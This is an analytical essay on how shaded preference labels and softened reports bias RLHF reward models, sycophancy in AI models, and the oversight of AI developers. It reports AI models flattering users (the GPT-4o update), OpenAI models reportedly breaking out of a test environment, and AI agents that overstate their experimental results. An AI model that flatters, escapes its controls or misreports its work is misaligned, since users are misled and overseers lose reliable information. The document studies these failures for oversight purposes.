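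On moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged to be wrong, Chatbot Arena's users favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. The margin was 3.4 points among the crowdworkers Anthropic hired for HH-RLHF, and people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. The datasets differ in their users, models and instructions, so the comparison can't show that being paid reduces the bias. But Chatbot Arena's users are members of the public comparing models, with no reviewer to satisfy, so their votes show that a strong preference for agreement can arise without a superior involved.

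Hiding labels from the client would not change this taste, because the rater would choose the same reply in private. A model may also flatter users even if its raters weren't trying to please anyone. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the habit to another source, the "teacher" model that a developer uses to generate preference data. The researchers asked models factual multiple-choice questions, told them their answers were wrong, and counted how often the models abandoned a correct answer. A model could pick up the habit from its teacher even when the training data looked neutral.

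## How shaded labels enter the reward model and the trained system

Nobody has measured how often preference raters shade their labels, but one can calculate how a given amount of shading would affect a model trained on them. A fairly small share of false labels can reverse what the policy learns if they all favour the same kind of reply, while the same number of random mistakes would hardly matter.

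### From the labels to the reward

Suppose that 60% of raters' sincere choices favour the blunt reply to the panicking presenter. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits those choices scores the blunt reply above the warm one by

ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41

Suppose a share q of the labels always goes to the warm reply because raters think the client wants it, and the rest are sincere. The blunt reply then wins 0.6(1 − q) of the time. The gap reaches zero at q = 1/6, where this win rate is one-half. With any more shading, the reward model ranks the warm reply higher. At q = 0.25, the blunt reply wins 45% of the time and the gap is ln(0.45/0.55), or −0.20.

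The share of false labels is smaller than q, since some raters who defer to the client would have picked the warm reply anyway. At q = 1/6, only one label in ten contradicts the rater's sincere judgement. The more evenly sincere choices are split, the smaller the q needed to reverse the ranking. The threshold is 9% for a 55–45 split and 44% for a 90–10 split.

The demand experiments by de Quidt and colleagues give a rough idea of whether such amounts are plausible. By the same conversion as before, a hint about what the client expects would lower the blunt reply's win rate from 60% to about 57%, leaving it ahead. An open request for a favour would lower it to about 48%, just enough to reverse the ranking. Neither figure includes the effect of a reviewer who can end the rater's contract.

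Collecting more labels doesn't remove the error. With 100 labels and a true win rate of 45%, the estimated gap of −0.20 has a standard error of 0.20, so the developer might still get the right ranking by luck. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is 0.02, and the developer is almost certain to get the wrong ranking.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes the same argument about raters whose work distresses them. In one of its examples, distress affects the raters who produce 20% of the labels and makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of reply. That reply's overall win rate rises by three points, however many people the developer hires. If the raters work in groups of 200 and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones. This makes the developer's estimate less precise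 but doesn't change the three-point shift. The numbers are hypothetical, since nobody has measured either the shift or the correlation among preference raters.

Testing the reward model on labels held back from training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, wouldn't expose a bias that those labels share with the training labels. At q = 0.25, a reward model that prefers the warm reply correctly predicts 55% of the held-back labels, while one that recovered the raters' sincere preference predicts 45%. A developer who chose between them by this test would keep the biased model.

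### From the reward to the policy

Training pushes the policy towards replies with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. If training works perfectly, the result is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(βr(y))

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving reply y, π(y) is the trained policy's, and r(y) is the reward. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The number β is the optimisation strength, which is larger when the penalty is weaker. With only two possible replies, training multiplies the odds of the blunt one by e^(β × gap).

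If a starting model gives each reply half the time and the optimisation strength is 10, sincere labels multiply the odds of the blunt reply by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The policy then gives the blunt reply 98% of the time. If a quarter of the labels automatically go to the warm reply, that share falls to 12%.

| Share of labels that always go to the warm reply (q) | Labels won by the blunt reply | Reward gap in its favour | How often the trained policy gives it |
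|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 10% | 54% | 0.16 | 83% |
| 16.7% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 25% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 40% | 36% | −0.58 | 0.3% |

The strength of 10 is arbitrary. At a strength of 1, the policy would give the blunt reply as often as the labels favour it, so 60% or 45% of the time. Stronger optimisation increases the lead of whichever reply the labels favour.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training by having the policy write several replies and keeping the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. If the policy is again equally likely to write either reply and makes four attempts, the user gets the lower-scoring reply only when all four attempts produce it, which happens 6% of the time. The chance that the user gets the blunt reply therefore falls from 94% to 6% as soon as q passes one-sixth. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of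 the replies, so a tiny reward gap does as much damage as a large one.

### What corrupted labels do to real reward models

Real reward models generalise from many different pairs, so they won't fit any one pair exactly. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the effect of false labels by training two reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data after randomly swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" replies in some pairs. The average reward gap halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. For evenly matched replies, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts 25%, between the two results.

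The standard accuracy test counts how often the reward model scores the chosen reply higher. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu then had an AI model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, used the corrupted reward models to pick the best, and scored the picks with the uncorrupted one. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, but the corrupted model's own scores for them kept rising as it had more replies to choose from.

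Wu also found that swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps (the easy pairs) left most of the signal intact, while swapping those on the 30% with the smallest gaps (the hard pairs) nearly destroyed it. This matters because evidence from expert witnesses suggests that people favour the payer mainly on close calls. But Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, regardless of what the replies were like. Raters who shade towards warmth would leave many of those labels unchanged, and would teach the reward model to score warm replies higher as well as weakening what it had learned before.

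Errors of this size can also go unnoticed in practice. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, affected which reply counted as better in nearly half of the examples. People found it months after release by looking through the data.

### Why common clean-up methods fail

The simplest way to clean up labels is majority voting, in which several people label each pair and the developer keeps the most common answer. If their mistakes are independent and each person is right more often than wrong, larger panels are more accurate. But in the example with q = 0.25, each label has only a 45% chance of favouring the blunt reply, so a panel of nine picks it just 38% of the time. A reward model trained on the panels' choices has a gap of −0.49, and the policy gives the blunt reply less than 1% of the time, down from 12% without the vote.

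*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) found similar behaviour in simulations of raters whose accuracy differed between two groups. Majority voting exaggerated the disparity between the groups when fewer than 15 raters labelled each item. When most raters were wrong more often than right, adding raters did not bring the disparity to its true value.

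Dawid–Skene aggregation, which dates from 1979, tries to do better by giving reliable raters more weight. It has no right answers to check them against, so it estimates reliability from agreement. *DAiSEE* (2016), a set of videos labelled for boredom and engagement, sets out the procedure:

1. Estimate the correct label for each item from everybody's answers.
2. Compare each rater's answers with those estimates to get her error rate.
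3. Estimate the correct labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the results settle.

Suppose five people label a large set of pairs, each with a warmer and a blunter reply. Three always choose the warmer reply to please the client. The other two choose the better reply, which is the warmer one in half of the pairs. The first step always treats the warmer reply as correct, because it has at least three votes. The second step then gives the first three raters an error rate of zero and the two candid raters an error rate of 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The procedure then gives the candid raters' labels no weight, and repeating it changes nothing. A vendor that used these error rates to decide whom to keep would dismiss the two candid raters.

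With three candid raters and two who shade, the same procedure would correctly discount the two, so it works against shading by a minority. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) reports this pattern for a related method, which estimated raters' errors less accurately in simulations where unreliable workers outnumbered reliable ones. If all raters shade about equally often, though, none stands out as unreliable, and weighting improves little on a majority vote.

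Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 raters split 80/20 between two groups that sincerely disagreed on some items. Majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three related methods recovered the larger group's opinions well, but recovered the smaller group's less well as disagreement became more common. Ivey and colleagues warn that such methods can make good raters look bad. Their method avoids this by estimating a separate answer for each group, but it needs to know who belongs to which group. Raters who shade their labels don't identify themselves, and separate answers still wouldn't show which group was sincere.

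Some developers remove suspicious raters. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three filters based on rating behaviour, using two datasets in which other checks had already identified careless or dishonest raters. The filters often removed people who merely disagreed. On one dataset, none classified raters more accurately than a rule that removed nobody. Most also struggled to catch simulated raters who always gave the most common answer. A rater who always gives the expected answer would produce a similar pattern of ratings.

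A different approach is to leave the labels alone and correct the training for their errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for DPO, a method that trains the policy directly on preference labels without a separate reward model. The correction assumes that every label has the same chance ε of being reversed. For a single pair of replies, it amounts to replacing the observed win rate w with

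(w − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

At q = 0.25, 15% of the labels contradict the rater's sincere choice. If 15% of labels were reversed at random, the blunt reply's win rate would fall from 60% to 57%, and the formula would restore it to 60%. But the shaded labels give a win rate of 45%, which the formula lowers to 43%. The formula moves every win rate further from 50%, so once shading has reversed the ranking, the correction increases the error.

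#### Evidence from panels of AI judges

The best measurements of shared errors come from panels of AI models, which developers increasingly use to produce labels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related. The right answer was taken to be the majority view of 100 people. The models made so many of the same mistakes that their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. Majority voting was right 72.0% of the time and the Dawid–Skene method 70.7%, whereas equally accurate independent judges would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

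Human panels did better, with Kohli estimating that ten people's labels on these tasks were worth four to six independent votes. But those people were judging logic and had no client's taste to guess, so raters who all want to please the same client might share more errors.

Adding judges may not help even when each is right more often than wrong. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, proved that methods which assume independent errors can keep making a fixed share of mistakes no matter how many judges vote. This happens when the judges sometimes all choose the same wrong answer, because these methods count each vote as separate evidence. In tests with six AI judges, methods that allowed for dependence did better, for example raising accuracy at judging relevance from 82% to 90%. But dependence alone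 doesn't show who is right, since the two candid raters in the five-rater example also agree with each other every time.

### The general result

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia, extends this reasoning from two replies to all the replies a model might give. It concerns model sycophancy towards users who hold a false belief, such as someone who asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. A reply can agree with the user or correct them, and the paper examines when training makes the policy agree more often.

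Let g be 1 for a reply that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. Under the ideal training described above, the change in how often the policy agrees is exactly

Cov₀(g, e^(βr)) / E₀[e^(βr)]

Here E₀ and Cov₀ are the average and covariance over the starting model's replies. The covariance is positive when agreeing replies tend to have a larger e^(βr) than the others, so training increases agreement exactly when agreeing replies are over-represented among those with high rewards. A similar formula holds for best-of-N, with a reply's rank among the starting model's replies in place of e^(βr).

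The change also depends on how often the starting model already agrees with the user. If it nearly always corrects the user, training has little agreement to amplify. The same is true of the warm reply. With a reward gap of 0.20 in its favour and a strength of 10, training raises the warm reply's frequency from 50% to 88%, but a model that starts at 1% reaches only 7%.

#### The mean-gap condition

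When optimisation is weak, agreement increases if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the mean reward gap.

Average rewards can be a poor guide to what strong optimisation favours, because e^(βr) gives far more weight to the few highest rewards. Suppose that every agreeing reply scores 1, while 99 in 100 correcting replies score 0 and the other one scores 3. Agreeing replies average 1 and correcting replies 0.03, so weak optimisation favours agreement. But once β, the strength of optimisation, passes about 1.3, the policy's rate of agreement starts to fall as it gives more of the rare corrections that score 3. Above about 2.25, the policy agrees less often than the starting model did.

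#### The labeller-bias statistic

The reward gap comes from raters' choices between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. For each pair, let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing reply. The bias statistic B is the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over all pairs, weighted by how often the starting model would produce each reply. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly and the developer has unlimited data, B equals the mean reward gap, so the reward model favours agreement on average if B is positive.

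B can be negative even when agreeing replies win most comparisons. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where agreeing would be absurd. Agreeing replies then win 54% of all comparisons, but B is −0.09 and their average reward is lower, because the few decisive losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

When the formula fits less well, Shapira and colleagues can guarantee a positive reward gap only if B is large enough. If every P lies between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by two percentage points on average, B has to exceed 0.22. The 0.20 advantage that shading gave the warm reply would fall just short of that, though a B below the threshold may still produce a positive gap.

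#### The experiments

To see how common such gaps are, the researchers took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they had an AI model write 64 replies that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human preferences. The replies that supported the user had a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" than when the user tentatively suggested an answer, and it was similar across the three reward models.

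They then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a separate model. As N grew, the chosen replies agreed with the user more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction. The model also agreed with users more after RLHF than before it.

These results support the second half of the theory, from the reward to the policy. They provide little evidence about the first half, because the researchers did not collect labels or measure B in the raters whose choices trained the reward models. The gaps may also partly reflect style. A reply from a model told to support the user probably sounds more encouraging than one from a model told to be accurate, and a reward model could favour it for that reason. On most prompts, the reward models preferred the correction.

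#### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest change to training that stops it from increasing agreement. On prompts with a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing reply:

λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀)

In this formula, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing replies and m₀ is the average among correcting ones. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced. Calculating λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also describes a single penalty for all prompts, which keeps agreement from increasing on average.

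The researchers did not test the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. The penalty's weakest point is probably that it requires an automatic detector of agreement. Users often only imply what they believe, and a strongly optimised policy may find replies that flatter the user without triggering the detector.

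### From pleasing a user to pleasing a client

The covariance formula holds for any trait of a reply, so g can stand for warmth or anything else raters think the client wants. Choosing the prompts is harder. Shapira and colleagues could select prompts containing a false belief because they knew the right answers. To study a client's taste, researchers would need prompts on which raters would sincerely prefer the reply without the trait, and they can't identify those prompts from shaded labels.

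A positive B no longer shows that something has gone wrong, because raters may sincerely like warmth. The effect of shading is the measured B minus the B that sincere labels would give. In the example with q = 0.25, B for warmth is 0.20 but would be −0.41 if every label were sincere, so shading has added 0.61. A developer that saw only the 0.20 would have no reason to suspect shading.

A reward model may also learn a client's taste more easily than it learns to flatter users. To reward agreement with users, it has to infer what each user believes. A client's supposed taste for warmth is the same on every prompt, so the reward model only has to detect warm language. It could then add a bonus of about 0.61 to all warm replies, including those to prompts on which nobody shaded their labels. With that bonus, it would score a warm reply above a blunt one even if a majority of labellers sincerely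 preferred the blunt reply, as long as that majority was less than about 65%. How far a real reward model would generalise in this way is an open question.

The penalty also carries over, but it helps less. In the two-reply example it is 0.20, which cancels the warm reply's whole advantage, so training no longer makes the policy warmer. The policy gives each reply half the time, as the starting model did. Sincere labels would have taught it to give the blunt reply 98% of the time, but the penalty can't supply the judgements that raters withheld.

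### When shading does little harm

Shading mostly cancels out when its direction is random, as it could be if raters disagreed about whether the client wants warm or blunt replies. If 15% of the labels were reversed at random, the policy in the example would still give the blunt reply 94% of the time. Experiments on real data also show that reward models can withstand a good deal of random error. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that flipped labels mainly made reward models less confident, moving their predictions towards 50%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels remained competitive with one trained on clean data.

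*Beyond Binary Preferences* also found that shifting ratings systematically up or down the scale made almost no difference. A rater who rates every reply a point too high to please the client therefore does little damage. The reward model learns from the differences between replies, so she does harm when she is more generous to one kind of reply than another.

Shading also does less harm when the reward model cannot detect what prompted it. Suppose raters give a quarter of their labels to whichever reply is on the left of the screen, because they believe the client puts its favourite there. If the software places replies at random, the reward model cannot tell from the text which replies were favoured. The blunt reply still wins 57.5% of the time, and the policy gives it 95% of the time.

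Rare shading is usually harmless too. If only 5% of the labels go automatically to the warm reply, the policy still gives the blunt one 94% of the time, and best-of-N isn't affected because the ranking is unchanged. But a low overall rate can hide heavy shading on one kind of message. If messages from distressed users make up a tenth of the data and receive all of the automatic labels, half of the labels on those messages are automatic. The blunt reply then wins only 30% of the time there, and the trained policy almost never gives it to distressed users, even though raters sincerely thought it was better for them.

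## Written reports to the people who oversee AI systems

A company can decide whether to release a model based on a single written report. Executives, board members and regulators rarely read the test conversations. They read test results, incident reports and safety evaluations, often summarized by someone else. Someone writing a report has more freedom than a rater choosing between two replies, because she decides what to mention, how strongly to put it and what to compare it with.

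### How true sentences can mislead

Take the tester who finds that a model gives dangerous advice when a user insists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she runs 1,000 conversations about doses of medicine. In 500 of them the user asks once, and the model recommends a dangerous dose 5 times. In the other 500 the user keeps insisting, and the model gives way 60 times, or 12%. The model now on sale gives way to 6% of insistent users, and last year's model gave way to 20%. She could write any of these sentences without lying:

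| What she writes | How she gets there |
|---|---|
| The model gave safe advice in 99% of ordinary conversations | Leaves out the insistent users |
| The model can be too accommodating when users persist | Gives no rate and mentions no danger |
| The model gives way 40% less often than last year's | Compares it with the worst earlier model |
| The model gives way twice as often as the one it would replace | Compares it with the model now on sale |
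| The model gave dangerous advice in 6.5% of tests | Pools both kinds of conversation |
| The model would give dangerous advice in about 1.2% of conversations | Assumes that one user in fifty insists |

She could also put the 12% in an appendix. The report would then be complete, but an executive with ten minutes to read it would probably never see the figure.

Every summary leaves something out, so an omission doesn't prove that the tester shaded her report. She did so only if she chose her opening sentence to suit the reader. If the reader asks how often the model gave way to insistent users, the tester must supply the number or lie. But the reader has to think of that danger before she can ask about it, and a good report is supposed to alert her to it.

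### What several levels of management do to a warning

The economist Gordon Tullock, who had spent nine years in the US State Department, compared communication in a bureaucracy to "whispering down the lane", the children's game in which a message changes as it passes from ear to ear. According to Econlib's review of his book *Bureaucracy*, he argued that errors increase exponentially with the number of people in the chain and also grow with the complexity of the message. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) expected officials to distort what they tell their superiors, and these distortions often to accumulate from level to level. The people at the top of a tall hierarchy might then see a situation as better, and closer to their own preconceptions, than it is.

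Oliver Williamson put the accumulation into a formula in 1967. If a share α of what matters survives each step between levels, then α multiplied by itself once for every step survives the whole chain. Suppose a tester's warning has to get past five levels, each of which drops it with probability 0.2. The chance that it reaches the top is

0.8⁵ = 0.33

Two-thirds of warnings are lost even though each manager passes on four out of five. For 90% of warnings to get through, each manager could drop only about 2%.

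Hearing no warning is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose one model in five has a serious fault, and the testers always find it and never raise a false alarm. An executive who hears no warning and trusts the reporting chain completely will conclude that the model is safe, but the chance of a fault has fallen only from 20% to 14%.

A warning can also reach the executive in a weaker form. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 60% chance of an incident, which is odds of 3 to 2. If five people condense the text in turn and each cuts the odds by a third, the executive reads of a 16% chance. None of the five made a drastic change, and each may have thought that the draft sounded a little alarmist.

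The loss Williamson described can occur without shading. He expected it even where subordinates fully share their superiors' aims, and more of it where they don't. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed along stories and pictures. In one chain, eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous person's copy, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat, though nobody was trying to please anyone. Random garbling like this would exaggerate some warnings and weaken others, whereas shading mostly shifts reports in one direction, as it did in the survey of software status reports.

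### When the levels do not decide separately

The figure of one-third is calculated as if managers at each level decided independently. Real managers work for the same company and read the same paragraph, so their decisions are probably related, and the result depends heavily on how they are related.

| How the five levels decide | Warnings that reach the top |
|---|---|
| Each drops a random 20% of what reaches it | 33% |
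| All five object to the same 20% | 80% |
| Each objects to a different 20% | None |
| Half of all warnings are awkward, and each level drops 40% of those and none of the rest | 54% |

If all five managers object to the same things, the first removes them and the other four have nothing left to remove, so the extra levels do no harm. If the managers have different worries, such as legal exposure at one level and the release date at another, together they can block everything.

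The last row is perhaps the most realistic. More warnings get through than under independence, but they are mainly the ones nobody minded passing on, and only 8% of the awkward warnings arrive. An organisation could look healthy if judged by its total number of warnings and still lose nearly every one that would displease an executive.

The formula also keeps the drop rate the same as levels are added, and theorists disagree about whether it would be. Reitzig and Maciejovsky set out two opposing predictions before testing them on field data. Information economists expect middle managers in taller hierarchies to pass more suggestions upward, because the managers don't want the company to miss a good one. Organisational psychologists expect them to pass fewer, because the managers worry about how superiors will judge them and feel they have little control. A manager deciding whether to forward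 a safety warning could feel both pressures.

### Rival channels and direct checks

Downs himself gave the usual reply to this pessimism, which is that the people at the top need duplicate channels and ways around the middle of a hierarchy, even if these look wasteful, to check how much the official channel distorts information. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations*, a simulation study based on Williamson's model, compared a second hierarchy of this kind with mentoring and with stronger ties between each boss and subordinate, in organisations of 3 to 11 levels.

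In the five-level example, 33% of warnings arrive. Adding a second, fully independent chain would raise that share to 55%, and halving the drop rate at each level of the existing chain would raise it to 59%. Letting the tester write to someone one level below the executive would raise it to 80%.

But a second reporting chain adds little if everyone in both chains knows what the executive hopes to hear. When half the warnings are awkward, it only raises the share that reach the executive from 54% to 57%. Two departments that both know the release date has been announced are less independent than they look on the organisation chart.

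Direct checks don't have this weakness. Tullock favoured reviewing subordinates' work at random and without notice, which he thought would discourage office politics with little effort. An executive could do the same by reading 20 conversations picked at random from the tester's 1,000. Since 6.5% of the 1,000 contain dangerous advice, she would see at least one example about three times in four, regardless of what was in the summary. The check is weak against rare faults, though. If the model gave dangerous advice once in a thousand conversations, she would almost certainly miss it.

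### The testers who felt that something was off

The best-documented AI case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

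Before the release, staff ran the model through automated tests and safety evaluations. Experienced employees spent time talking to it, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The automated tests looked good and the users seemed to like the new version, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back based on those impressions alone, but released it because users responded positively. It later called this the wrong decision.

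On this account, the people in charge knew about the testers' candid report of unease, but gave it too little weight and overruled it. Willison (2025), a software developer who commented on the case at the time, also concluded that the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B results over the testers. OpenAI's admission on this point is fairly credible, because saying that nobody had noticed anything would have made its managers look better.

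The testers could still have softened their views earlier, when they reported them to OpenAI. "Slightly off" may have been what they thought, or a polite version of something stronger. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet no tester explicitly flagged it, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. They may not have recognised what bothered them, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that would have helped them identify it. Nothing OpenAI published suggests that anyone held back, but only the testers' notes, or answers they gave in confidence, could settle the question.

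The favourable metrics deserved less trust than they got. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test measured the same kind of rating, among other things. A model trained to win approval was likely to do well on a measure of approval. The same problem applies to reward models tested on held-back labels. The testers were among the few people in the process who judged the model by another standard.

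OpenAI has since promised to let qualitative signals block a release even when the A/B tests look good. This should help candid testers, but it also gives product managers more reason to try to influence testers' opinions, which is the problem Milgrom and Roberts described. Managers had little reason to do this when those opinions never blocked a release.

### Warnings from staff in 2025 and 2026

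In a similar second case from OpenAI, two employees e-mailed top executives in 2026 to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which is based partly on those messages, reports that executives told the employees the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. The employees had not softened their warning or sent it through layers of management, so neither of these explains why it failed.

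The evidence on fear is more recent and more disputed. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the company's safety committees. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside experts, and that employees must now guess what the rules are. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during the investigation of a serious incident that summer.

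OpenAI disputes this. It said publicly that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also denies punishing anyone for being outspoken and says it has not abandoned its safety commitments.

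What the remaining staff believe about the dismissals matters more for reporting than who is right about them. One man interviewed by Milliken and colleagues became a "yes man" after a single rebuke. But in their letter, Korbak and colleagues describe other people's fear, not their own, and they don't allege that anyone has altered a finding. They also give evidence on the other side, writing that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the dismissals.

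The clearest complaints about withheld findings concern economics rather than safety. An OpenAI economist named Cunningham wrote on leaving that the economic research team was more or less acting as the company's advocacy arm, according to Gizmodo's summary of a WIRED article. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* relays anonymous claims that the company had become warier of publishing on job losses and preferred positive results, such as a finding that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. The company's chief economist reportedly answers to its head of global affairs. A researcher there could easily guess which results her superiors would welcome. However, this testimony comes from one named employee and several unnamed ones, and it concerns what the company told the public.

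Companies sometimes publish bad news about themselves. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, notes that the company also downgraded the verdict it had given in February. This was an honest correction, but it also shows that an overly favourable report can come from ignorance, because people cannot report a gap they have not found.

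The public cases from these two years mostly show candid warnings that failed, and no documented case shows AI safety staff softening a finding to please a superior. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because journalists can read an ignored warning in an e-mail but have nothing to compare with a warning that someone toned down before sending. They would find many more ignored warnings than softened ones even if softening were common.

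### Outside evaluators who need the developer's permission

An outside evaluator has no manager or prospect of promotion at the developer, but she may still depend on it for payment, access or permission to publish. Downs expected the leaders of large organisations to fear thorough outside investigations, since they know how much goes on below them that their official goals can't justify. Stockfisch argued in a RAND report on American defence management that the quality of information would not improve until officials recognised how it depended on the incentives to produce that information.

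Evaluators have good reasons to want more access. Until recently, they could often test only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught that summer's incidents, which began much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks lie in the AI company's own monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can examine only from inside.

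In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the following month that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and share reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally.

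The arrangement still leaves the developer some control. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A redaction may sensibly remove instructions that would help an attacker, but readers can't easily tell whether it has removed something embarrassing instead.

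Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. Friendship could bias a report even if money and access were secure, much as fifteen minutes with a lawyer biased the expert witnesses. But METR volunteered the information, which an organisation bent on pleasing its hosts might not have done.

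The risk of losing access can tempt even an evaluator who cares only about safety to soften her findings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she finds one serious problem a year. If she words her findings gently, the developer renews her access with probability 0.9 each year, and she can expect to make ten findings in all. If she is blunt, the probability is 0.6 and she can expect to make two and a half. Gentle wording then prevents more harm overall as long as a gentle finding prevents more than a quarter as much harm as a blunt one. Morris's adviser likewise misreports now so that her superior will listen to her later.

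An evaluator has less reason to soften its findings if dropping it would hurt the developer. Anthropic announced METR's access publicly, so ending it after a harsh report would attract attention. If bluntness lowered the chance of renewal only from 0.9 to 0.88, a gentle finding would need more than five-sixths of the effect of a blunt one to be the better choice. METR has also publicly questioned the methodology of risk reports, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) covers the dispute. This one disagreement is some evidence that dependence doesn't silence METR, though it can't show that METR holds nothing back.

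OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, including METR and Apollo Research. The company says this fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord, in which AI developers pledged to work with external evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but points out that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. The access a developer gives an evaluator can shape her report even if she is entirely candid about what she saw.

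Evaluators' findings can be overridden, as the GPT-4o testers' concerns were. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute the developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. A fixed claim gives the report's author less freedom to choose a flattering baseline, although someone still has to decide which claims to test.

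### When an AI system writes the report

AI agents increasingly run experiments and write up the results, and their reports could also be too optimistic. One reason is that an agent may misjudge what counts as a good result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. One recurring fault was poor judgement about what is worth publishing.

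Training might add a bias that resembles an indirect form of rater sycophancy. If the people or models that grade research reports during training prefer reports of success, training will make such reports more common.

Even without any such preference, an agent can overstate its results by reporting the best of many attempts, as human researchers also do. If it tries 20 variants of a method and none has any effect, luck will still make the best score look, on average, almost two standard deviations better than the truth.

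Experiments could separate these explanations. An agent could rerun its best variant on fresh data before writing its report, which would remove the error due to luck. Researchers could also give identical results to many copies of a model and tell half that the reader hopes the method works and half that the reader hopes it fails. Any difference between the two sets of reports would come from what the model had learned about pleasing its reader.

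## Detecting shaded reports and correcting the data

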